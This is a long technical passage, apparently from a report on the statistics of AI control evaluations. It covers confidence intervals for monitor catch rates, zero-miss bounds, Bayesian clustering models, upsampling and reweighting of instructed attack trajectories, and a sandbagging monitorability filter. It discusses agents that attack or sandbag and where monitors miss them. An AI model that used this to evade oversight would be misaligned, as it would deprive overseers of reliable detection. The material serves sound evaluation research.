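Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how often such intervals, at a nominal 95% level, contain the score on the full set. Qiu drew many samples of 100 school maths problems and many samples of 40 coding tasks from software repositories. The maths problems were built from templates, and problems from the same template differ only in details. Qiu computed each interval by resampling whole templates or repositories.

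| Sample | Groups × problems per group | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 50 × 2 | 97% |
| Maths problems | 20 × 5 | 93% |
| Maths problems | 10 × 10 | 85% |
| Coding tasks | 8 × 5 | 91% |
| Coding tasks | 4 × 10 | 82% |
| Coding tasks | 2 × 20 | 53% |
| Coding tasks | 1 × 40 | 0% |

With one repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has zero width. The maths figures are somewhat better than they would be for an unlimited population, because Qiu drew without replacement from only 250 templates, and such draws vary less. The earlier example of 40 tasks in eight simulated workplaces has the same layout as the 8 × 5 row, so a bootstrap over workplaces would probably give intervals that are a little too narrow.

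Ignoring the groups makes coverage worse. For the ten templates, normal intervals that treated all 100 problems as independent had 51% coverage, compared with 85% for the bootstrap.

Qiu's remedy is to estimate the ICC from other data and widen the simple interval by the square root of the design effect. A pilot on 15 other maths questions gave an ICC of 0.74. With ten problems per template, the widening factor is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77, which raises the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the scores' observed standard deviation of 9.2. The wider intervals had coverage of between 93% and 98% on the grouped maths samples. Evaluators who have tested earlier monitors on similar tasks could estimate the ICC from those tests.

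The correction worked less well for another measure, whether at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeded. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. A control evaluation that reports whether at least one of several attacks escaped the monitor uses the same kind of measure, so the correction may not be enough there.

### No misses

If the monitor catches every attack, every resample has a catch rate of 100%, and the bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100%. Published results contain zero-width intervals like this. When Li and colleagues ran their agents without the extra instructions, five of the six models took no unsafe actions, though many of these agents did very little and a large share of runs ended within three steps. The paper lists each of the five intervals as 0% to 0%, but with 24 safety tasks, a sample rate of zero is consistent with a population rate above 10%.

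The bootstrap does little better if all the misses come from one task. Suppose the monitor misses all five attacks on one of 40 tasks and catches the other 195. The observed miss rate is 2.5%, and the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 7.5%. An exact interval for one failure in 40 independent tasks runs from 0.1% to 13.2%.

To get an exact bound for the case with no misses, start from a true miss rate q. The probability of no misses in n independent trajectories is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this probability 5%:

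q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a monitor misses none of n independent trajectories, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. If the true miss rate were any higher, a result with no misses would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. For 200 trajectories, the bound is 1.5%. This formula is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which also works when there are misses. The interval's endpoints are the rates at which a count at least as extreme as the observed one would have a small fixed probability.

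Whether n should be 200 or 40 in the running example depends on the claim. For the average miss rate on these 40 tasks, 1.5% is a valid bound even if miss rates differ between tasks, provided the runs are independent. The probability of no misses overall is the product of each task's probability of no misses. For a given average miss rate, this product is largest when every task has the same rate, so differences between tasks make a result with no misses less likely.

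For the wider population of tasks, the safe choice is to count each task as one observation, which gives a bound of 7.2% with n = 40. This bound is valid because it can be computed from the first trajectory on each task alone. If the tasks are independent random draws from the population, these 40 outcomes are also independent, and each is a miss with probability equal to the population's overall miss rate, so the formula applies to them. Leaving out the other 160 trajectories loses information but does not make the bound wrong.

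The 7.2% bound is conservative if misses are spread evenly across tasks, but it is exact in the worst case, where the monitor misses every attack on 7.2% of tasks and none on the rest. A sample of 40 tasks then has a 5% chance of including none of the tasks where the monitor fails. Sampling more tasks would reduce that chance, but running even a thousand trajectories per task would not. If there are no misses, the bound for the population is 1.5% with 200 tasks and 1% with 299.

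The same approach works when there are a few misses. The analyst counts a task as failed if the monitor missed at least one attack on it. Two failed tasks out of 40 give a one-sided 95% upper bound of 14.9% on the task failure rate. This is also an upper bound on the miss rate for single trajectories, because the monitor is at least as likely to miss an attack in five attempts at a task as in one.

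Whether an exact interval is valid depends on how the evaluators collected the data. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, used exact intervals to bound robots' success rates from only a few trial runs. They recommend fixing the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions in advance. The bound becomes invalid if evaluators run trials until enough succeed, or if the environment changes partway through, for example as daylight fades. A control team would make the first mistake if it stopped as soon as it had a long enough streak of catches.

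Vincent and colleagues also describe a bound that is slightly tighter than Clopper-Pearson. It adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. This bound has exactly the stated confidence level, but two analysts with the same data can get different answers. When every trial succeeds, there is also a 5% chance that the lower bound on the success rate is 100%. That would be hard to defend in a safety case, even though the bound is valid over many repetitions.

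With little data, exact intervals are often too wide to settle a question. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) examined whether restarting a coding agent before it finishes improves its chance of success. In one comparison, restarting appeared to raise the success rate by 2.29 points, but the whole gain came from one failed attempt on one task. When they used exact intervals widened to account for multiple comparisons, none of the 103 comparisons was conclusive.

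### Normal approximations in small evaluations

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for most evaluations. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed, which justifies the two-standard-error interval. Miller would use clustered standard errors when questions come in groups, and reserve the bootstrap for complicated sampling schemes or statistics. The theorem requires a large number of questions, but Miller does not say how large, though one of his illustrations has 164.

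In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue that intervals based on the normal approximation are unsafe below a few hundred observations. They simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At 100 questions, 95% normal intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals with 10,000 resamples also contained it less than 95% of the time. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary, while Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones had coverage close to 95%.

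Later simulations support their view of the bootstrap. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested methods on samples of up to 100 items, using artificial data and subsets of real benchmark results. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly all the tests, and Arawjo advises against using them for samples of fewer than 100 items. For a single rate, he recommends the Wilson interval.

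But these simulations used one result per item. Arawjo's software also offers intervals for repeated runs, but the paper does not test them. Bowyer and colleagues did simulate grouped questions, and neither simple nor clustered normal intervals reached the stated coverage in small samples. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that included the groups reached it at every sample size. This is partly because they drew the simulated data from the same distributions that the model used as its prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. When they changed the true rates but kept the prior, the Bayesian intervals' coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the normal intervals.

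The two sides agree about large evaluations, since Bowyer and colleagues accept normal intervals for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But Bowyer and colleagues have the better case for most control evaluations, which have far fewer tasks. A good monitor's catch rate is also close to 100%, where the normal approximation is least accurate. If a monitor misses 2% of attacks and the evaluators run 100 independent trajectories, there is a 13% chance that they see no misses. The normal interval then has zero width and excludes the true rate. Overall, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 87% of the time.

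The Wilson interval avoids this by changing which standard error it uses. The normal interval uses the standard error at the observed rate, p̂, which is zero if p̂ is 100%. The Wilson interval includes every candidate rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

with the standard error calculated at the candidate rate. With no misses in 200 independent trajectories, it runs from 98.1% to 100%.

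For grouped data, an analyst can approximate a Wilson interval by replacing n with the number of trajectories divided by the design effect. In the 40-task example, this gives an n of about 68, and the normal interval from 83% to 97% becomes a Wilson interval from 81% to 95%. The lower end, which is the one that matters for safety, drops by two points. This shortcut still requires an estimate of the ICC and does not fix the problems of having few tasks.

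### Bayesian models

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the catch rate before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. This produces a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the catch rate, given the model and the prior. With a uniform prior, which treats all catch rates between 0 and 100% as equally likely, k catches in n independent trajectories give a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, and the analyst reads the interval from its percentiles. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends this method from yes-or-no outcomes to graded ones, and lets analysts include earlier results in the prior where they can justify it.

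Analysing repeated attacks on the same tasks requires a model with two levels. In a beta-binomial model, each task has its own catch probability, drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ and concentration d. The number of catches in N attacks on a task then follows a binomial distribution with that task's probability. A large d means the tasks have similar catch probabilities. The ICC in this model is 1/(d + 1), so a d of 1 corresponds to an ICC of 0.5.

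Bowyer and colleagues fit the model with a uniform prior for θ and a prior for d that has a mean of 1. They draw many pairs of θ and d from these priors, weight each pair by how well it predicts the observed counts, and redraw pairs in proportion to the weights. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the redrawn θ values are the ends of the 95% interval. Its width reflects both how much the task rates differ and how uncertain that difference is.

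Hierarchical models can include further levels, such as tasks within workplaces or differences between attacking models. HiBayES, a framework from UK AISI, fits such models to evaluation results. *LearnLM* (2024), which tested AI tutors, used hierarchical regressions because the same people rated each system several times.

These models always return an interval with some width, even when the monitor misses nothing, but in that case the prior strongly affects the interval. For 200 independent trajectories with no misses, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on the miss rate. The Jeffreys prior, another common default that puts more weight near 0 and 100%, gives about 1.0%.

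Assumptions about clustering matter more, because a result with no misses contains almost no information about the ICC. The next table uses the beta-binomial model with the ICC fixed in advance. It shows the population miss rate above which there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no misses on 40 tasks with five trajectories each.

| Assumed ICC | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
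| 0.2 | 2.1% |
| 0.48 | 3.2% |
| 0.8 | 5.1% |
| 1 | 7.2% |

A full Bayesian analysis averages over values of the ICC, weighted almost entirely by the prior. Two analysts with different priors could therefore report upper bounds of 2% and 5% from the same perfect result, and the data would not show which was closer.

Analysts can base the prior on earlier evaluations in which the monitor missed some attacks. They can also raise the flagging threshold on the current trajectories until some attacks go unflagged, then check how those misses are spread across tasks. Both methods assume that misses at the real threshold would cluster similarly. An analyst who cannot defend that assumption can still report the 7.2% bound, which requires only that the tasks are independent draws from the population.

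## Running more attack trajectories than would occur naturally

An agent that rarely attacks on its own produces few attack trajectories, so evaluators usually arrange for more, a practice called enrichment or upsampling. This distorts some measures but not others, depending on where the extra attacks come from.

### Too few natural attacks

Suppose an agent attacks in 1% of its runs and the monitor catches 90% of attacks. In 1,000 ordinary runs, evaluators can expect ten attacks. Even if tasks don't differ, a catch rate based on ten attacks has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. If the agent attacks only once in 10,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 runs contain no attacks, in which case evaluators can't compute a catch rate.

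The number of attacks is also random. With an attack rate of 1%, 1,000 runs will usually contain between 4 and 17 attacks. The standard error would be 15 points with 4 attacks and 7 with 17. After the runs, the analyst can treat the number of attacks, k, as fixed, because the monitor's chance of catching each attack doesn't depend on how many others there are. Before the runs, k is unknown, so the expected variance is p(1 − p) times the average of 1/k. That average is 0.113 here, higher than the 0.1 that exactly 10 attacks would give, because low counts raise it by more than high counts reduce it. The standard error to plan for is therefore 10.1 points.

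The rate of undetected attacks is harder still to measure directly. In this example they occur in 1% × 10% = 0.1% of runs. Owen's *Monte Carlo* (2018) shows that estimating a probability ε with a standard error of ε/10 takes about 100/ε independent runs, which is 100,000 here. If an event is rare enough, plain sampling will almost certainly give an estimate of zero (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2026).

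The problem is older than language models. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues note in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) that the better an agent performs, the harder it is to estimate its failure rate with confidence. For example, after 300,000 training episodes, a simulated humanoid in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) fell only about once in 110,000 episodes.

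Testing each task once can miss such behaviour completely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. With one answer per request at temperature 0, the model answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

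### New runs, copies and weights

Upsampling can mean generating new attack trajectories, copying stored ones, or giving stored ones more weight in the analysis, but only generating new ones adds information.

Control evaluations mostly generate new attack trajectories by instructing the agent to attack. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage detectors, did this in two environments. In SHADE-Arena, each agent ran 25 honest and 25 attack trajectories in each of 14 scenarios, or 700 in total. In BashArena, each agent ran 628 tasks once honestly and once with each of four side tasks, or 3,140 in total. The experimenters chose the share of attacks among the planned trajectories, which was half in SHADE-Arena and four fifths in BashArena.

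Copying stored trajectories makes the data set larger but not more informative. Suppose the monitor catches nine of ten natural attacks, and an analyst copies the data until there are 20 of each attack, giving 200 rows and 180 catches. The catch rate is still 90%, but the simple formula now gives a standard error of 2.1 points instead of 9.5, and an interval from 86% to 94%. The exact interval for the original ten attacks runs from 55% to 99.7%.

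If a dataset contains 20 copies of each of ten trajectories, the copies of one trajectory have an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 1. The design effect is therefore 20, and the effective sample size is 200/20 = 10, the number of original trajectories. Scoring each copy separately would reduce only the variance from monitor sampling.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a valid way to copy outputs, which is to duplicate them before they are finished rather than after. For example, the method might start 100 outputs, each with a weight of 1/100, and pause them at set points. At each pause, it groups the outputs by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It copies outputs in the promising groups, drops some from crowded groups, and splits each group's total weight equally among its members. The model then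 writes a fresh continuation for every copy.

If the method splits an unfinished output with a weight of 1/100 into five copies, each copy has a weight of 1/500. Each copy is then continued separately, which provides new information. If two of the five end in the event, they add 2/500 to its estimated probability. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the method groups the outputs. To use the method on an agent, evaluators would also have to save and restore the agent's files and tools at every pause.

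### When the catch rate stays unbiased

Let P(y | attack) be the probability that an attack by this agent takes the form of trajectory y, and let q(y) be the probability that the monitor flags y. The catch rate is

c = Σ P(y | attack) × q(y),

where the sum covers all possible attack trajectories. In ordinary use, the agent attacks with probability a, so the probability that a run is both an attack and flagged is a × c. Dividing by the probability of an attack, a, gives c.

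In an enriched evaluation, the evaluators replace the natural attack share a with a share e that they choose. If the added attacks come from the same distribution as natural ones, P(y | attack) doesn't change. The probability that a run is both an attack and flagged is then e × c, and dividing by e gives the catch rate c. With k attacks, the expected number of catches is kc, so the expected share caught is c for any k above zero. Enrichment therefore doesn't bias the estimated catch rate, and the larger k reduces its error.

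"The same distribution" includes the mix of tasks. Suppose two kinds of task are equally common. On routine tasks, the agent attacks in 4% of runs and the monitor catches 95% of the attacks. On unusual tasks, the agent attacks in 1% of runs and the monitor catches 60% of the attacks. Four fifths of natural attacks then happen on routine tasks, so the natural catch rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. An evaluation that runs equal numbers of attacks on both kinds of task will converge on 77.5%. That is a valid estimate of the average catch rate over tasks if the agent always attacks, but not of the catch rate on natural attacks.

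### Precision and the overall harm rate

Precision, the share of flags that are real attacks, depends on how common attacks are, as does any rate calculated over all runs. The next table uses a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% throughout.

| Attacks as a share of runs | 50% (enriched) | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| Runs with a missed attack | 5% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

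At a natural attack rate of 1%, more than five in six flags would be false alarms, even though almost every flag in the enriched evaluation would be a real attack. Precision also isn't comparable between evaluations. With the mixes planned in *Telling FIBS*, a monitor with these two rates would have a precision of 94.7% in SHADE-Arena and 98.6% in BashArena.

To correct for the extra attacks, the analyst weights each trajectory by the natural frequency of its type (attack or honest) divided by that type's frequency in the evaluation. If the evaluation has 200 attack and 200 honest trajectories and the natural attack rate is 1%, each attack gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each honest trajectory gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the monitor catches 180 attacks and raises ten false alarms, the caught attacks have a total weight of 3.6 and the false alarms 19.8, so precision is 3.6/23.4, or 15.4%.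 The 20 missed attacks have a total weight of 0.4 out of 400, or 0.1% of runs.

Calculating these weights requires the natural attack rate, which an enriched evaluation can't measure. Evaluators have to estimate it from ordinary runs, and if 1,000 of those contain no attack, they can only conclude that the rate is probably below 0.3%. Control evaluations mostly avoid having to estimate the rate by reporting results for the case where the agent attacks.

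### Inverse-probability weights

The same correction works within the attack trajectories. If the design included trajectory i with probability πᵢ, its weight is wᵢ = 1/πᵢ, and the estimated catch rate is

ĉ = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where xᵢ is 1 if the monitor flagged the trajectory and 0 if it missed it. A trajectory with one chance in ten of inclusion represents ten like it. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter. In the example with two kinds of task, routine attacks are 80% of natural attacks but 50% of the sample, so they get a weight of 1.6, and unusual ones get 0.4. The estimate returns to 88%. Audits that deliberately over-sample flagged transcripts need the same kind of weights.

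Evaluators can also use importance sampling, in which they sample from an altered model that misbehaves more often and reweight the results to match the original model. Angell and colleagues shift a model's internal activations towards harmful answers, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average is unbiased as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

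Reweighting is difficult for long agent trajectories because the weight is a product of probability ratios, one for each token the model generates. The tools' responses cancel out if the environment reacts to an action in the same way for both models. If the altered model gives every token in a trajectory a 1% higher probability than the original does, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 1/21,000. If it gives every token a 1% lower probability, the weight is about 23,000.

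In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the altered model to limit such differences. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, they report that their method is on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. But they tested small models on simple events, such as whether a particular token appears in an output of up to 50 tokens.

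They also split the variance of the estimated event rate into two parts:

variance = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Here μ is the event's probability under the original model, r is its probability under the altered one, N is the number of samples, and D measures how unequal the weights are among samples that contain the event. If attacks have a probability of 1%, plain sampling has r = 0.01 and D = 0, so the bracket is 99. Raising r to 0.5 would reduce it to 1 if the weights stayed equal. If D rose to 49, the bracket would be 99 again, and the extra attacks would give no improvement over plain sampling.

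### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. If the weights are fixed and each outcome has variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ² × Σw²/(Σw)². An unweighted average of n independent outcomes has variance σ²/n. Owen sets the two equal to get the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw².

With 100 attacks at a weight of 1.6 and 100 at 0.4, the effective size is 200²/272, or about 147.

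The effective sample size can be much smaller than the number of attacks sampled. Suppose evaluators draw on a log of past attacks and include every attack on a critical system, but only one in 100 of the rest. Suppose this gives them 195 attacks with a weight of 1 and five with a weight of 100. The weights add up to 695 and their squares to 50,195, so the effective size is 695²/50,195, or 9.6. For a catch rate of 90%, the standard error is about 9.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for 200 equally weighted attacks.

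The five heavy trajectories account for 72% of the total weight. If the monitor misses 20 of the 200 attacks, the weighted catch rate depends mostly on how many of those five it misses.

| Heavy trajectories missed | Other trajectories missed | Weighted catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 97.1% |
| 1 | 19 | 82.9% |
| 2 | 18 | 68.6% |

Owen describes a real calculation that went wrong in this way when using importance sampling to estimate the chance that a software project with an expected length of about 18 days would take more than 70. In the first attempt, 10,000 draws had an effective sample size of 4.9, and a single draw had 43% of the total weight.

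One remedy, which Owen calls a defensive mixture, is to draw a fixed share of the sample from the original model. If that share is 10%, no trajectory can have a weight above 10, because its combined sampling probability is at least a tenth of its probability under the original model.

An estimate can be poor despite a large effective size, or good despite a small one. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, derives the formula for effective size by treating the squared errors as unrelated to the weights. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, object that the formula ignores the quantity being estimated. For example, the 200,000 draws in Owen's improved version of the project calculation had an effective size of only 7,470, yet the estimate's variance was about 1,200 times lower than with plain sampling, because the method put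 the draws where the rare event happens.

The formula also fails to detect duplicate samples or missing kinds of attack. Elvira and colleagues point out that one sample copied N times with equal weights still has an effective size of N. If the altered model attacks in only one way while the original attacks in two, the second kind never appears in the sample, so the observed weights may be nearly equal and the effective size high. Yang and colleagues therefore use the formula only as a rough guide during training.

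For a catch rate, the analyst should compute the effective size from the attack trajectories alone. Including honest ones describes a different estimate.

### Prompted, filtered and abandoned attacks

In most control evaluations, evaluators tell the agent to attack, so the added attacks don't come from the natural distribution. The evaluation then measures the catch rate for instructed attacks, which is a lower bound on the natural catch rate only if instructed attacks are at least as hard to catch as natural ones. More runs with the same prompt can't establish that. In principle, evaluators could correct for the difference by weighting the trajectories, but they would need each trajectory's probability under the agent's natural behaviour, and the agent might almost never produce these attacks without the instructions.

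Uesato and colleagues explicitly assumed that earlier versions of an agent, which failed more often, failed in ways related to the final agent's failures. They used the earlier versions to learn which starting conditions were dangerous, tested the final agent mainly under those conditions, and weighted the results to recover its true failure rate. If the assumption had been wrong, the method would have been inefficient, but the weights would still have kept the estimate unbiased. An evaluation with prompted attacks and no weights lacks that protection. It can show that an attack gets past the monitor, but not how often this would happen. Sinha and colleagues draw the same distinction between finding failures and estimating how often they occur.

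Keeping only successful attacks also changes which catch rate is measured. In the invented counts at the start, the monitor caught 75% of all attacks but 70% of successful ones. An evaluator who runs the agent until it has made 100 successful attacks, and discards the failures, is measuring the second rate. That is the relevant rate if only successful attacks do harm, but the evaluator should state in the report that it excludes failed attacks.

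Counting refusals as attacks can make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose an agent refuses 60 of 200 attack instructions, and the monitor flags 54 of those refusals and 84 of the 140 real attempts. Including the refusals raises the catch rate from 60% to 69%. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested monitors on 647 harmful requests, with thresholds set for a 1% false alarm rate. The monitors caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Most of these monitors read only the request, so the ratios may not carry over to monitors that read whole trajectories.

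Dropping refusals is therefore right if the claim is about attacks that the agent attempts. It is harder to decide whether to drop runs in which the agent starts an attack and then gives up. The agent may already have done something that the monitor should catch, and if agents give up more often on difficult tasks, dropping those runs changes the mix of tasks. Evaluators should decide which kinds of runs to drop before they look at the monitor's scores, and publish how many they dropped from each task.

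When an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, it is uncertain whether the agent refuses a given task. Karne counted a request as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight samples. A request that the model answers 5% of the time has a 66% chance of being refused in all eight, so it would usually be wrongly counted as refused.

### Selecting on noisy outcomes

OpenAI found that this kind of misclassification had distorted one of its own measurements. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) describes tests of whether a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. In some tests, the researchers run each problem with and without an intervention meant to cause a certain behaviour, such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), and take 30 samples in each arm. The estimated effect is the rate of the behaviour with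 the intervention minus the rate without it.

If the intervention has no effect, the monitor has nothing to detect, so the original analysis kept only problems with an estimated effect above zero. But when the true effect is zero, nearly half of the estimates are positive by chance. Suppose that 90 of 100 problems have no true effect, ten have a large one, and the behaviour occurs in 20% of samples without the intervention. The filter would keep all ten real cases and about 40 of the others, so roughly four in five of the problems it kept would have no true effect.

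This produced a false result in one training run, where the monitorability score for sandbagging appeared to fall in the later stages as the average effect fell towards zero. Guan and colleagues conclude that the score increasingly came from problems on which the model had simply made mistakes, so the monitor was marked down for failing to detect sandbagging that was not there. When they read the samples by hand, they found that many of the wrong answers were not the ones the intervention had hinted at.

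Keeping a problem only if its estimated effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error removes most of the noise but exaggerates the remaining effects. In the same example, the standard error for a problem with no true effect is about 10 points, so such a problem passes only if chance gives it an apparent effect of at least about 20 points. An analysis of the same samples would then count that effect as real.

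Guan and colleagues instead use different samples for selection and for measurement. They call this method a cross-fit filter, and it works as follows for each problem.

1. Randomly split the 30 samples in each arm into 18 for selection and 12 for measurement.
2. Compute the effect and its standard error from the 18 selection samples per arm. Keep the problem only if the effect is more than 1.96 times the standard error.
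3. For a problem that passes, compute the monitorability score from the other 12 samples per arm, provided that they also show a positive effect.
4. Combine the scores of the remaining problems as usual. If fewer than 10% of all problems remain, report no score.

The split works because a lucky result in the selection samples has no influence on the measurement samples. A problem with no true effect has roughly a 1 in 40 chance of passing step 2, and its effect in the measurement samples will average zero. Step 3 reintroduces a little selection, but in the example only about one of the 90 problems with no true effect would get through, compared with about 40 before. When Guan and colleagues applied the filter to the training run, fewer than 10% of the problems remained from about step 600 onwards, so the apparent fall disappeared because there was no longer a reliable score to report.

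The filter also removes problems where the intervention has a real effect. With 18 samples per arm, a problem has only about a 27% chance of passing if the intervention raises the behaviour from 20% to 40%, but almost always passes if it rises from 20% to 80%. The final score is therefore based on problems with large effects, with only 12 samples per arm for each.

The same bias can arise in a control evaluation when the evaluators choose the most dangerous attack policy from several candidates. Suppose they test ten policies with 50 trajectories each, and the true catch rate is 90% for all of them. The lowest of the ten observed rates will be about 83% on average, so reporting it would understate the monitor's catch rate by about seven points. To avoid this, the evaluators can use those 500 trajectories to choose a policy, then run that policy again and report the catch rate from the new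 trajectories alone. Yang and colleagues similarly draw new samples from their altered model for the final estimate after training.

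## Experiments that repeat the agent, the monitor or both

Planning an evaluation requires repeated runs to estimate the ICC and how much of the variation between runs comes from the monitor. Several teams have now run agents repeatedly on a large scale, but nearly all of them recorded whether the agent completed its task, not whether a monitor caught the agent.

### Ten runs of twelve coding agents

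Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on 500 software problems, using two agent frameworks and two temperatures. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times, which produced 60,000 trajectories. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, which is the better figure to compare with other experiments because the gap between the best and worst run grows as runs are added.

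Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this variation. The standard deviations were 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0 and 0.7 to 1.5 points at the temperatures recommended for each model, and this difference could easily be due to chance. Runs at temperature 0 mostly just diverged later. For one agent, the first differing token was typically the 56th, compared with the 5th at temperature 1. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then phrased its next step slightly differently. One run searched a single file and put the fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

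The earlier ICC estimate of 0.50 came from one of these configurations, which had a mean score of 34.4% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is imprecise. The table gives the 95% interval for the true standard deviation as a multiple of the estimate, assuming run scores are normally distributed.

| Number of runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
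| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.3 |

The true standard deviation for this configuration could therefore be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.7 points. The ICC would be 0.76 at 1.0 points and 0 at 2.1 points, the standard deviation we would expect if every problem had the same chance of success. So the ten run scores alone are compatible with any ICC from 0 to 0.76.

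Pooling the variances of all twelve configurations gives an average ICC of 0.51, with an interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. Repeated attempts at the same problem provide a second check. In the 34.4% configuration, the agent solved 52.9% of problems at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. The next table compares these figures with what different ICCs would produce. The rows for 0.5 and 0.6 assume that success probabilities follow a beta distribution across problems.

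| ICC | Solved at least once in five | Solved all five times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 54% | 17% |
| 1 | 34% | 34% |
| Observed | 52.9% | 15.5% |

The observed figures fit an ICC of about 0.6. This method is less sensitive to anything that affects a whole run, such as an overloaded server. Such a disturbance would raise the standard deviation between runs and make the first estimate of the ICC too low. The gap between 0.50 and 0.6 could easily be due to chance.

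The ICC also depends on the agent. Over five attempts at the same problems, another model, Devstral-2, solved 63.5% on average, 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time. Those figures fit an ICC of about 0.7. An evaluator who changes the agent can't assume the old ICC still applies, even on the same tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs it takes to tell two agents apart on the same tasks. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, nine runs of each agent give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, and a difference of 1 point takes 36 runs of each. Control evaluations usually have far fewer than 500 tasks, so the result of a single run through the tasks varies more. In the earlier example with 40 tasks and a 90% catch rate, the catch rate measured from one attack on each task has a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Detecting a five-point difference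 between two attack policies would then take about eight runs of each.

### How widely the ICC varies

Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents up to 64 times on each question from two benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES. GAIA questions require reasoning and tools such as web search, while FRAMES questions require combining facts from several documents. With so many runs, the bias that inflated their estimates at two runs per question is negligible, but the ICCs still ranged from 0.30 to 0.77.

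Accuracy does not predict where in this range an agent will fall. On FRAMES, GPT-5 with web search was more accurate than GPT-4o with web search (77% against 64%) but less consistent, with an ICC of 0.50 against 0.74. On GAIA, GPT-5 was more accurate and more consistent at all three difficulty levels.

The lowest ICC, 0.30, came from GPT-4o on the 26 hardest GAIA questions. GPT-4o answered these correctly in 6.6% of runs, which is an average of fewer than two correct answers per attempt at the full set, so replacing one or two questions could have changed the ICC considerably. The same problem affects a monitor that misses few attacks, because its ICC depends on the few tasks where it misses them.

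Scoring error also affects these ICCs. A language model decided whether each answer was correct, and Mustahsan and colleagues did not check how consistently it did so. They also counted runs that exceeded 120 seconds as wrong, so a slow server could turn a correct answer into a failure. Inconsistent scoring and timeouts both add variation between runs of the same question, which lowers the ICC.

Li and colleagues avoided scoring noise in CLAWSBENCH, their benchmark of office tasks, by using a program that compares the databases before and after each run and always scores the same result the same way. Their pilot ran one agent 30 times on each of 40 tasks and produced the ICC of 0.48 used in the 40-task example. They do not state which outcome that ICC describes, but readers can calculate a separate ICC for each outcome from the pilot's reliability figures.

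The reliability of a task average over k runs is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between tasks:

reliability = k × ICC / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC].

For task success, Li and colleagues report a reliability of 0.933 with ten runs, which implies an ICC of 0.58. Their figures for 20 and 30 runs imply almost the same ICC. For unsafe actions, such as forwarding confidential files, they report a reliability of 0.843 with ten runs, which implies an ICC of 0.35.

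| Outcome | Tasks and runs per task | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problem solved | 500 tasks, 10 runs | 0.51 (average of 12 configurations) |
| GAIA question answered correctly | 26 to 86 questions, 64 runs | 0.30 to 0.77 |
| FRAMES question answered correctly | 50 questions, 64 runs | 0.50 to 0.74 |
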